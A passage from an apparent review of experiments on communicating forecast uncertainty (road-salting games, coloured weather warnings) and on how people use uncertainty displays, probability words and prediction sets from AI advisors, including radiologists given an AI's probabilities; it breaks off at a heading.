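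A useful forecast can also lower average income (the paper's Proposition 4). Suppose the chance of drought is 25%. Ordinary seed that earns $500 in a good year and $100 in a drought averages $400, while drought-tolerant seed that earns $420 and $300 averages $390. A family that could not survive on $100 is right to switch to the drought-tolerant seed when it learns of the risk, but a trial that measured average income would record a $10 loss.

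The team therefore propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions. The number of farmers who benefit on average is at least the expected number who change a decision after one forecast (Proposition 5). Under the same assumptions, a trial can detect changes in decisions at least as reliably as changes in outcomes (Proposition 6). A survey of sowing dates needs fewer farmers than a survey of incomes, because incomes also vary with pests and prices.

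This is a sensible way around the problem of shared weather, but it assumes much of what a sceptic would want to test. The forecasts must be calibrated and include what farmers believe they share with the forecaster, and farmers must understand the forecasts and choose well. A farmer who reads a 30% chance of onset as "no rain" and cancels the sowing has also changed a decision, and would count as a beneficiary under Proposition 5.

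Aitken and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in India, in which farmers who received monsoon forecasts changed what they planted and how much they invested, as evidence that farmers respond to forecasts. Aitken and colleagues do not report how recipients of the 2025 messages responded. The ministry sent a forecast to 38 million people, but some of them may not have read it, believed it or had any decision left to change.

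## Laboratory experiments with forecasts and paid decisions

Laboratory experimenters can show several groups the same weather, change only the form of the forecast, and pay people according to their decisions. They also set the probabilities, so they can judge a decision by its expected cost instead of its outcome. This allows a direct comparison between forms of forecast, although the decisions are simpler and the stakes smaller than in real life.

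### Adding uncertainty to a bare forecast

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) had 51 Penn State students manage a town's roads for three games of 30 nights each. Salting cost 1,000 tokens. The penalty for an untreated freeze ranged from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday, so the cost-loss ratio varied between 0.5 and 0.1, and the best probability threshold for salting changed during the week. Each student was paid a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left from one randomly chosen game.

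Everyone saw the same forecasts of the overnight low. One group knew only that the average error was about 2°F. A second group also saw each night's standard error and knew that the temperature had a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard error of the forecast. A third group saw the standard error and the chance of freezing.

| Report | Expected profit per game (thousand tokens) | Risk (variance of profit, millions) | Actual profit per game (thousand tokens) |
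|---|---|---|---|
| Expected low only | 14.2 | 46.4 | 14.5 |
| With standard error | 15.6 | 32.0 | 14.5 |
| With standard error and chance of freezing | 15.8 | 33.8 | 14.7 |

Showing students the standard error raised their expected profit by about 10% and cut their risk by about 30%. Adding the chance of freezing made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because students who knew the standard error could already judge roughly how likely a freeze was. With only 15 to 19 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. No group saw the chance of freezing without the standard error, so the experiment could not measure its value on its own.

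The groups' actual profits were almost the same, because 90 nights were too few for better decisions to outweigh luck.

The benefit of uncertainty information was largest in the first game and only weakly significant in the third. Roulston and colleagues compared the best possible rule with a simple rule of salting whenever the expected low is within 2°F of freezing. The two rules disagree on six nights in the first game, two in the second and three in the third. On every other night, a student who followed the simple rule would have made the right decision without any information about uncertainty.

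LeClerc's thesis, supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, reports larger experiments with a similar task. They used the town manager's costs in play money ($1,000 for salt and $6,000 for an untreated freeze), so the threshold for salting was again 17%. In the first experiment, 284 psychology students (after exclusions) each decided whether to salt on 120 nights. All saw the expected low. Some also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, some saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), and some saw a recommendation to salt or not. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

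The table shows how much more each group's decisions cost per night, in expectation, than the best possible decisions.

| Report | Accurate forecasts first: accurate nights | Accurate first: poor nights | Accurate first: average | Poor forecasts first: accurate nights | Poor first: poor nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | $223 | $165 | $452 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | $205 | $165 | $400 |
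| Recommendation | $127 | $459 | $293 | $169 | $382 |
| Expected low only | $140 | $521 | $330 | $179 | $453 |

Among the 150 students who began with accurate forecasts, those given percentages or frequencies did best, with no significant difference between the two formats. Students given the recommendation did not do significantly better than those given the bare forecast. Among the 134 who began with poor forecasts, the form of the report made no significant difference. These students still distrusted the forecasts after they improved, rating their trust in the accurate ones at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 among students who saw accurate forecasts first.

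Numbers also helped students respond correctly to a less accurate forecaster. The forecaster's larger errors made a freeze more likely on nights with an expected low slightly above freezing. LeClerc compared matched nights on which salting was the right choice at both levels of accuracy. With the less accurate forecaster, students given percentages or frequencies salted more often (72% of the time, compared with 64%), while the other students salted less often (58%, compared with 63%).

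All four groups would have done better by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night, so the forecasts had negative relative economic value for them. On the accurate nights, the best possible decisions cost an average of $924 a night, only $76 less than always salting. On the poor nights, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so always salting was the best policy. The forecasts also had negative relative economic value in LeClerc's next two experiments. In the game that Roulston and colleagues designed, salting every night would have left no profit, so even the students with the bare forecast gained a great deal from it.

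### Probabilities and recommendations compared

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested whether people decide better with a recommendation or a probability. They assigned 240 students to eight treatments, 30 to each. In each of 100 rounds, a student either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The probability of the loss changed from round to round but averaged 50%.

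The cost was 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest. A student who knew only the 50% average should always pay when the cost is 25 and always take the risk when it is 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action. In some rounds, the forecast showed that the student should do the opposite. The table shows how often students made the choice with the best expected result.

| Report | Status quo right, cost 25 | Status quo right, cost 75 | Departure right, cost 25 | Departure right, cost 75 |
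|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 50% average | 70% | 77% | 28% | 22% |
| Probability each round | 78% | 81% | 94% | 88% |
| Recommendation each round | 87% | 86% | 68% | 62% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 91% | 82% |

Recommendations were better at keeping students to the status quo when it was right, and probabilities were much better at getting them to depart from it. Giving students both preserved most of each advantage.

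Across all rounds, accuracy differed less between the formats than the table suggests. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, departures were right in about a quarter of the rounds. Under that assumption, students at the low cost chose correctly about 82% of the time with probabilities and 83% with recommendations. At the high cost, the figures were about 83% and 80%. The formats differed mainly in which rounds students got wrong. This matters for an overseer who normally lets an AI system run, because acting on a monitor's alarm means departing from that habit.

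Counting correct choices also gives every mistake the same weight. Paying 75 tokens to avoid a 74% chance of losing 100 wastes one token on average, while paying 75 to avoid a 10% chance wastes 65. Students who saw the probabilities could tell these cases apart, and the risks they took had a lower average probability of loss than those taken by students who didn't see them.

Recommendations clearly helped in this experiment but not in LeClerc's first one, and the difference may come from what the comparison groups knew. Bolton and Katok's comparison group knew only the 50% average, while LeClerc's saw the expected low. That low was so closely related to the chance of freezing (a correlation of −0.91 on the accurate nights) that a recommendation added little. Bolton and Katok also assured students that following the advice would earn the most money on average. LeClerc's students knew only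 that a computer system had weighed the forecast and the costs, and they followed its advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

Both laboratories tried explaining the rule behind the recommendation. LeClerc showed one group how dividing $1,000 by $6,000 gives a threshold of 17%, and told another that following the advice would pay off in the long run even if it often seemed wrong. Neither explanation improved the 164 students' decisions, which cost about $1,075 a night with an explanation and $1,082 with the advice alone. Bolton and Katok explained their rule to some of the 118 students in a second study at a different university. The explanation had no significant effect on how often students chose correctly, but adding the probability again produced more of the right departures. The explanation was the same in every round, so it could not help anyone distinguish a close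 call from a clear one.

The case for adding a recommendation to a probability is weaker than the case for adding a probability to a recommendation. In LeClerc's third experiment, students who had both did better than students with only the forecast, at $1,034 to $1,054 a night against $1,121, but no group had numbers without advice. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reports that the combination was no better than numbers alone. Bolton and Katok's table also shows no statistically significant differences between "both" and "probability". A recommendation that fits the user's costs therefore appears to do little harm when added to a probability, but it may not help much.

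### One warning for users with different costs

The recommendations in these experiments always used the student's own costs and losses, which a public warning cannot do. *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, by Mu, Kaplan and Dankers, tested the UK Met Office's coloured warnings on 341 University of Exeter students, whose losses changed from round to round. In each of 60 rounds, the student could pay 500 tokens to move goods into a warehouse before a possible storm.

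The Met Office chooses a warning's colour from a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of impact. One group of students saw the grid with a tick in the exact box, a second saw the colour and an unmarked grid, and a third saw only the colour. The likelihood levels meant chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which the students had to learn from experience. The table shows how often they made the choice with the highest expected profit.

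| Losses | Grid with tick | Colour and unmarked grid | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same for every level of impact (925 to 1,075) | 82% | 68% | 64% |
| Much larger for the two highest levels (300, 400, 1,600, 1,700) | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| Average over all four sets of losses | 83% | 76% | 77% |

Students who would lose about 1,000 tokens in any storm needed to know whether the chance of a storm was above 50%, which the colour did not show. For those with large losses only at the two highest levels, the colour alone worked as well as the exact box. The unmarked grid did not help, which suggests that knowing how a warning system works in general does not replace information about the particular case. In this respect, the grid resembles the explanations tried by Bolton and Katok and by LeClerc.

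The tick had a modest effect on profit. Students who saw it made choices with an expected profit of 1,541 tokens a round, compared with 1,520 for those who saw only the colour and 1,561 for the best possible choices. The tick therefore closed about half of the 41-token gap. Mu and colleagues analysed the 20,460 decisions as if each were independent, although they came from only 341 people, so the smaller differences are less certain than their statistical tests imply.

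### False alarms and trust

Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of recommendations in departure rounds to false alarms. They counted a forecast as a false alarm whenever the action it implied turned out badly, even if it had been the right choice at the time, so a probability forecast could be a false alarm too. In their statistical model, the odds of following a forecast that called for a departure fell by about 5% with each earlier false alarm, other things being equal, and by about 9% when students saw only recommendations.

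False alarms had no significant effect on students' willingness to follow forecasts that supported the status quo. Bolton and Katok suggest that people who lose faith in a forecast fall back on what they would have done without one. A recommendation may lose more credibility than a probability because it sounds certain. People told only to "pay the cost" aren't warned that the loss might not occur, as they would be if told it had an 80% chance of occurring. In the second study, explaining the rule slightly reduced the damage from false alarms, but giving the probability reduced it more.

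LeClerc tested whether an advisor could keep people's trust by warning less often, as Roulston and Smith had suggested. The 354 students faced 60 nights, and it froze on 18 of them. An untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the right threshold for treating was a 20% chance of freezing. The advice used one of four thresholds, and half of the students who received advice also saw the chance of freezing. The last two columns give the expected cost of students' decisions per night.

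| Threshold for advising salt | False alarms / all alarms | Freezes missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 / 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 / 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 / 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 / 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students given only the expected low paid $1,084. Adding the percentage to the correct 20% advice saved students $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance, but this was a mild test of Roulston and Smith's idea because the higher threshold reduced the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%.

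Trust was a poor measure of the quality of the advice. It rose as false alarms became rarer and was highest, by a small margin, for the 40% threshold. Anyone who followed that advice exactly would have paid $1,138 a night on average, compared with $920 for the 20% advice. A developer who chose the threshold by asking users how much they trusted the system would have picked the worst of the four. Students given the 40% advice avoided much of the extra expense by not always following it.

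Evidence from other settings is mixed. Mu and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made students ignore warnings, but the students saw an amber or red warning in at most 23% of the rounds in which protection was unnecessary. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would leave again, and other research in which past false alarms contributed to decisions to stay. The laboratory results also cover too narrow a range to extrapolate safely to the database overseer described earlier. In LeClerc's experiment, between 53% and 68% of alarms were false, whereas the overseer might rightly pause for alarms of which more than 99% are false.

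### Risk-taking and the break-even point

In LeClerc's first experiment, percentages improved some decisions and worsened others, because seeing a low chance of freezing made students less likely to salt whether or not salting was worthwhile. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, and salting was the right choice, students with percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those with only the forecast. When the chance was between 10% and 16%, and salting was a waste, students with percentages salted 10% of the time, compared with 30% for those with only the forecast.

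Many of them may not have known where the break-even point was. When LeClerc asked about their strategies, only two of the 155 students given percentages or frequencies described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. The few in the percentage group who reported a cut-off put it at 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. In Bolton and Katok's game, the possible loss was 100 tokens, so the break-even percentage was simply the cost, 25 or 75. This may partly explain why students there used probabilities so well. None of these experiments gave people both a probability and the break-even point in a task where that point was hard to work out, so they do not show how much stating it would help.

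LeClerc's other explanation is that people prefer to gamble when all their options are losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this with a choice between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the same outcomes were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, 78% chose the gamble. Salting is a certain loss, so a manager might prefer to risk a larger one.

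The way LeClerc paid the students may have encouraged this. They received a dollar for every $1,000 above a final balance of $24,000, the balance that salting every night would leave. Salting every night therefore earned nothing, and a student who gambled and lost could do no worse. In some conditions of the experiment on false alarms, students could earn the minimum prize by salting every night, and LeClerc excluded those who did. The other laboratories also framed protection as a certain loss, but they did not set payments so that always protecting earned nothing. Mu and colleagues found that students were slightly too cautious on average, and Bolton and Katok found some caution among students who saw the probabilities. Ignorance of the threshold is therefore a more convincing explanation than a general taste for gambling over losses.

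Low percentages had a much larger effect on a decision about a rare event. LeClerc gave 286 students the usual choice about salt, plus a special salt for temperatures of 0°F or below. The special salt cost $2,000 and prevented a penalty of $12,000. On one night, the chance of temperatures that low was 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the group. Some students saw this percentage. Others saw a comparison of odds, such as "the odds are 13.5 times greater tonight" than on a typical winter night, and the rest saw only the expected low, between 2°F and 6°F. The table shows how many bought the special salt.

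| Chance of 0°F or below | Percentage | Comparison of odds | Expected low only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% | 29% | 91% | 83% |

Among students who saw only a forecast of 2°F, 83% protected the roads when the chance was 31%, compared with 29% of those who also saw the percentage. A forecast of 2°F looks close to 0°F, while a 31% chance may make the event seem unlikely. On the other nights, students who saw percentages made the best decisions of the three groups.

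LeClerc concludes that comparing odds can make people too cautious, because 41% of the students who saw such a comparison bought the special salt at a 10% chance, below the break-even point of 2,000/12,000, or 17%. But that calculation leaves out the cost of ordinary salt. With an expected low of 6°F, the roads were almost certain to freeze and needed at least the ordinary treatment, at $1,000. The special salt therefore cost only $1,000 more and was worth buying at any chance above 1/12, or 8.3%. At 10%, ordinary salt would cost $2,200 on average, including the expected penalty, against $2,000 for the special salt. Buying the special salt was the right choice at all four levels, so the experiment does not show that comparing odds made students too cautious.

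A comparison of odds can still mislead people, since 13.5 times a tiny risk may be too small to matter. The result also comes from only one decision per student, with about 24 students in each cell of the table. Still, it is a warning for anyone who reports the chance of rare disasters, because a percentage without a break-even point can discourage people from taking protection they need.

### What students in a laboratory cannot show

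Roulston and colleagues, LeClerc, Bolton and Katok, and Mu and colleagues all recruited university students, who are probably more comfortable with percentages than the general public. In three more road-salting studies, reported in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) found that people with better numerical skills made better decisions when forecasts included numbers, but no group did substantially worse because of the numbers. People with better numerical skills also tended to do better whatever the format, which suggests that their advantage came partly from working out a strategy. LeClerc also describes an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers, many with little formal schooling, chose between maize and millet before spinning a wheel that showed the chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices improved over several rounds played for small cash prizes.

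Professionals differ from students in their incentives and information as well as their numerical skill. In Bolton and Katok's game, the largest possible loss in a round was worth ten cents. A road manager whose decision might lead to a fatal crash has a stronger reason to think carefully, but also a reason to salt whenever they might later have to explain why the roads were untreated. Managers may also have their own information, such as images from a camera on a bridge, which could improve their decisions or lead them to override good advice. The students had no such information, so the experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

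Most importantly, the probabilities in these experiments were accurate. Roulston and colleagues drew each temperature from the same distribution as the forecast, and LeClerc adjusted the sequence of nights so that freezes occurred about as often as the percentages implied. Even LeClerc's poor forecasts had accurate percentages, because these accounted for the larger errors. A student who trusted every number was therefore never misled. With an overconfident advisor, the same trust would be a weakness, and these experiments cannot show whether or how quickly people would notice the overconfidence.

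The students also knew exactly what each action cost and usually learned the outcome within seconds. An overseer who pauses an AI agent may never learn whether the pause prevented harm or was a false alarm.

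## Experiments in which people receive advice from AI

Unlike the students in the road-salting games, people who consult an AI may see overconfident probabilities and often know something the AI does not.

An uncertainty display can affect how much people trust the AI, how closely they follow its advice (reliance), how often their decisions are right, and how much harm their mistakes do. These effects don't have to occur together. If a display makes people slightly more likely to accept any answer, reliance rises, but accuracy rises only if most of the additional answers they accept are correct. Two doctors with equal accuracy can do very different amounts of harm if one misses cancers and the other orders unnecessary scans. Most experiments with AI advice measure trust, reliance or accuracy, and few measure harm.

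### Marking doubt in an assistant's answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 Americans with degrees but no medical job to answer eight hard medical questions. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before accepting or rejecting each answer.

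A control group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. Another 48 saw a bar showing the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each (the "relation level"). The last group saw a heat map that shaded each word according to how low a probability the model had assigned it (the "token level", named after tokens, the word fragments that language models generate).

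| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Relation level | 82% | 52% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Token level | 89% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

The heat map raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although a warning should lower agreement if the AI is wrong half the time. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not improve, possibly because the shading shows how predictable each word was rather than how likely the claim is to be true. A model can assign similar probabilities to "doctor" and "physician" while getting the fact right, or write a false statement in highly predictable words.

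The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Some of the checks they skipped may have been unnecessary. They searched the web 34% of the time when the answer was wrong, the same as the control group's rate for all answers, but only 16% of the time when it was right. Checking also didn't always lead to correct answers. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results got half of the questions right.

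None of the displays significantly changed participants' confidence in the AI's answers or their ratings of the system afterwards. A developer who relied on a trust survey would have missed the changes in participants' behavior.

Average costs can also differ with and without a display even when accuracy is the same. Suppose accepting a wrong medical answer costs $500 and rejecting a right one costs $100. At the rates in the table, the average cost per question is $138 without a display and $149 with the heat map. If the two costs are swapped, the averages are $69 and $57, respectively. These differences are only illustrative, because Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that the displays affected right and wrong answers differently. But they show why finding no change in accuracy is not enough to determine whether a display is useful to a particular person.

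The experiment also confounds the level of detail with the method of estimating uncertainty, because each of the three displays used its own method. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of such estimates, and suggest it as one reason accuracy did not rise.

### Helping people choose what to check

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays of the same uncertainty estimates. Eighteen participants, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before passing them on to an imaginary teammate. They could make up to five checks on each answer. In one answer, every sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens system ranked the most doubtful claims, explained the doubt about each, and suggested how to check it.

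| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Correct judgments about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. With 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in judgment, and it had no condition without uncertainty information. It also can't separate the effects of the ranking, the explanations and the suggested checks.

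The study still makes a good case for ranking claims by how doubtful they are when people can check only a few. Someone who can check five claims needs to know which five are most doubtful, and a system can rank claims well even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. But to decide whether a claim is safe to act on without checking it, a person needs the probability itself. A ranked list can also narrow people's attention to the claims the system picked out, a concern that six participants raised.

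### What readers think a model knows

Most answers from AI assistants come with no uncertainty display, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, and compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which the participants did not see.

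The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and task | Model's internal confidence | Readers of its normal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own errors, but almost none of it reached readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

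In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. Readers adjusted their confidence to the phrases, but they also had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers. This analysis simulated an honest assistant, because no participant used one that consistently matched its words to its confidence.

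Better judgments about the AI did not lead to better answers, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you don't have a better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Uncertainty information can help a great deal when the user can ask someone else. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are 80% likely to be right and half are 30% likely. A wrong answer costs $50, and an expert who is always right charges $20. If the user can't tell the two kinds of answer apart, they should ask the expert every time, because an average answer has a 45% chance of being wrong, for an expected cost of $22.50. If they can, they should ask only about the weaker half, which lowers the average cost to $15. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, but the user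 saves an average of $5 per question. An experiment that offers no expert and counts only correct answers can't detect this benefit.

### When a word means different things

Phrases such as "I am not sure" shift readers' trust in the right direction, but a decision often depends on the size of the shift. The wording also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

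Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to put numbers on 11 probability words and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher numbers for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is itself misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

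If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the probabilities assigned to them would add up to 100%. They add up to about 96% for the models but only 85% for people, so people on average infer a chance of failure 15 percentage points higher from "success is likely" than from "failure is unlikely". A model that treats the two sentences as nearly interchangeable can therefore change a reader's estimate even when its own estimate is the same.

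Agreement about definitions also doesn't show that a model uses the words accurately. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases. They then calculated, for each phrase, the probability that best predicted whether models' answers containing it were correct. The table compares the human ratings with the probabilities calculated for GPT-4o on science questions.

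| Phrase | Average human reading | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

On these figures, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The individual numbers are uncertain because Duan and colleagues fitted them to a few hundred questions, and they note that values for rare phrases are unstable. The 0% for "likely" probably reflects very few answers. But broader results support the same conclusion. On one set of school mathematics problems, anyone who gave GPT-4o's phrases their usual human meanings would have done worse than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with a score of 0.41. On the science questions, the same method beat two common technical measures of uncertainty. So a phrase that is informative in one subject may be misleading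 in another.

A word for probability is good enough when every reasonable interpretation of it leads to the same action. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10% can act on "likely". A number is safer when the threshold for acting falls within the range of meanings people give the word, or when several people must act on the same report. A number is also safer for rare but serious events, because "unlikely" could describe both a 2% and a 0.2% chance that an AI agent will destroy a database. An overseer who pauses the agent whenever that chance is above 0.4% should pause it only in the first case.

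A stated probability needs a reliable basis. If nobody has checked a model's stated 85% against how often it has been right at that confidence, the figure may be no more accurate than the word "likely", but it will look more precise. An advisor that has a track record but no good probability for the case at hand can report the record, for instance that about 70% of its answers to similar questions have been right.

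### Prediction sets compared with other lists

When a question has a fixed number of possible answers, an AI can give a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that grows longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a preregistered trial with three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, one group had no help, a second saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the correct answer about equally often.

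People given prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people given three-item lists in all three tasks. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and many contained only one. When a set contained one answer, participants could see which answer the model favored and infer that it was fairly confident. They could do neither with the three-item lists, which were always the same length and were shown without a ranking or probabilities. The trial therefore shows that people use information about uncertainty, but not that a set is the best way to provide it.

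Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with probabilities in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 categories. Participants had either no help, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set with 95% coverage. Some photographs were unaltered, and the model was well calibrated on these. The rest had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made the model much less accurate and its probabilities less reliable.

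People given prediction sets were less accurate than people given probabilities on the ordinary photographs, but more accurate on the degraded ones, especially when the sets were small. This fits the earlier argument that sets are most useful when a model's probabilities are unreliable. Degraded images violate the assumption behind the coverage guarantee, but the sets grew larger and still contained the right answer often enough to help.

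Long prediction sets are a practical drawback. Even for ordinary photographs, about one set in twenty had more than 100 labels, which few people would read carefully. Participants were also poor judges of what had helped them. They were willing to pay about the same for each kind of display and, if anything, slightly less for the sets.

A designer can go further and require people to choose from the set. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this requirement tended to produce more accurate decisions when the model was well calibrated. But when the set omits the right answer, even an expert who knows it has to choose a wrong one.

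All these trials mainly count correct labels. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each chosen label was from the correct one in a hierarchy of categories, so that confusing two breeds of dog counted as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a car. This measure is closer to a loss function than a count of correct labels is, but similar labels can still have very different consequences.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

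Experiments with doctors are a stronger test because doctors have expertise of their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists, most of them paid, assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists assessed some X-rays with the patient's clinical history, some with probabilities from an AI called CheXpert, some with both and some with neither. CheXpert, which dates from 2019, uses only the X-ray. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and studied its predictions for 50 example patients.

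No definitive test exists for most of the conditions, so the researchers compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing CheXpert's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

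Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's probability helped radiologists when it was close to zero, meaning the AI was confident that the patient did not have the condition, but made them less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong were correct less often with it.

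The result held across different versions of the experiment. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, points out that 35 of the radiologists saw the AI's predictions only on a second look at each case, so their results combine the effect of the AI with that of looking again. But most of the others assessed different cases with and without the AI, and the average effect was similar. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either.

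By Blackwell's theorem, seeing an extra probability cannot make an ideal user's decisions worse on average. The radiologists must therefore have combined the probability incorrectly with what they already knew.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how each radiologist revised an estimate:

**log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)**

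The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its prediction is among patients who have the condition than among those who don't. An ideal user would calculate this strength after allowing for what the X-ray had already shown them, and would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own opinion (d = 1). In the best-fitting version of the model, d is 0.88 but b is only 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion. They also treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

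Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI also estimates 50%, based entirely on the same shadow, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 50%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will see that its odds are four times the base odds, multiply their own odds by four, and arrive at 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI's estimate the low weight of 0.26 multiplies the odds by only 1.43 and arrives at 59%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 55%, the patient in either case gets treatment that the evidence does not justify.

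The harm comes from counting evidence twice. A radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still adjusts the estimate in the right direction, and adjusting it too little is better than not adjusting it. In this example, encouraging the radiologist to trust the AI more would make the error worse by moving the estimate from 59% towards 80%.

When the AI gave a probability of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. For example, suppose a radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives such shadows 70% when the disease is present. An AI probability of 30% is then a reason for doubt, even though it looks like evidence of disease when only 10% of patients have the condition.

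These estimates describe the radiologists as a group, but 48% of them improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Martin that found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

People seem to underweight AI advice even when it is given in words. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Participants still gave too much weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

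### When an advisor should hold back

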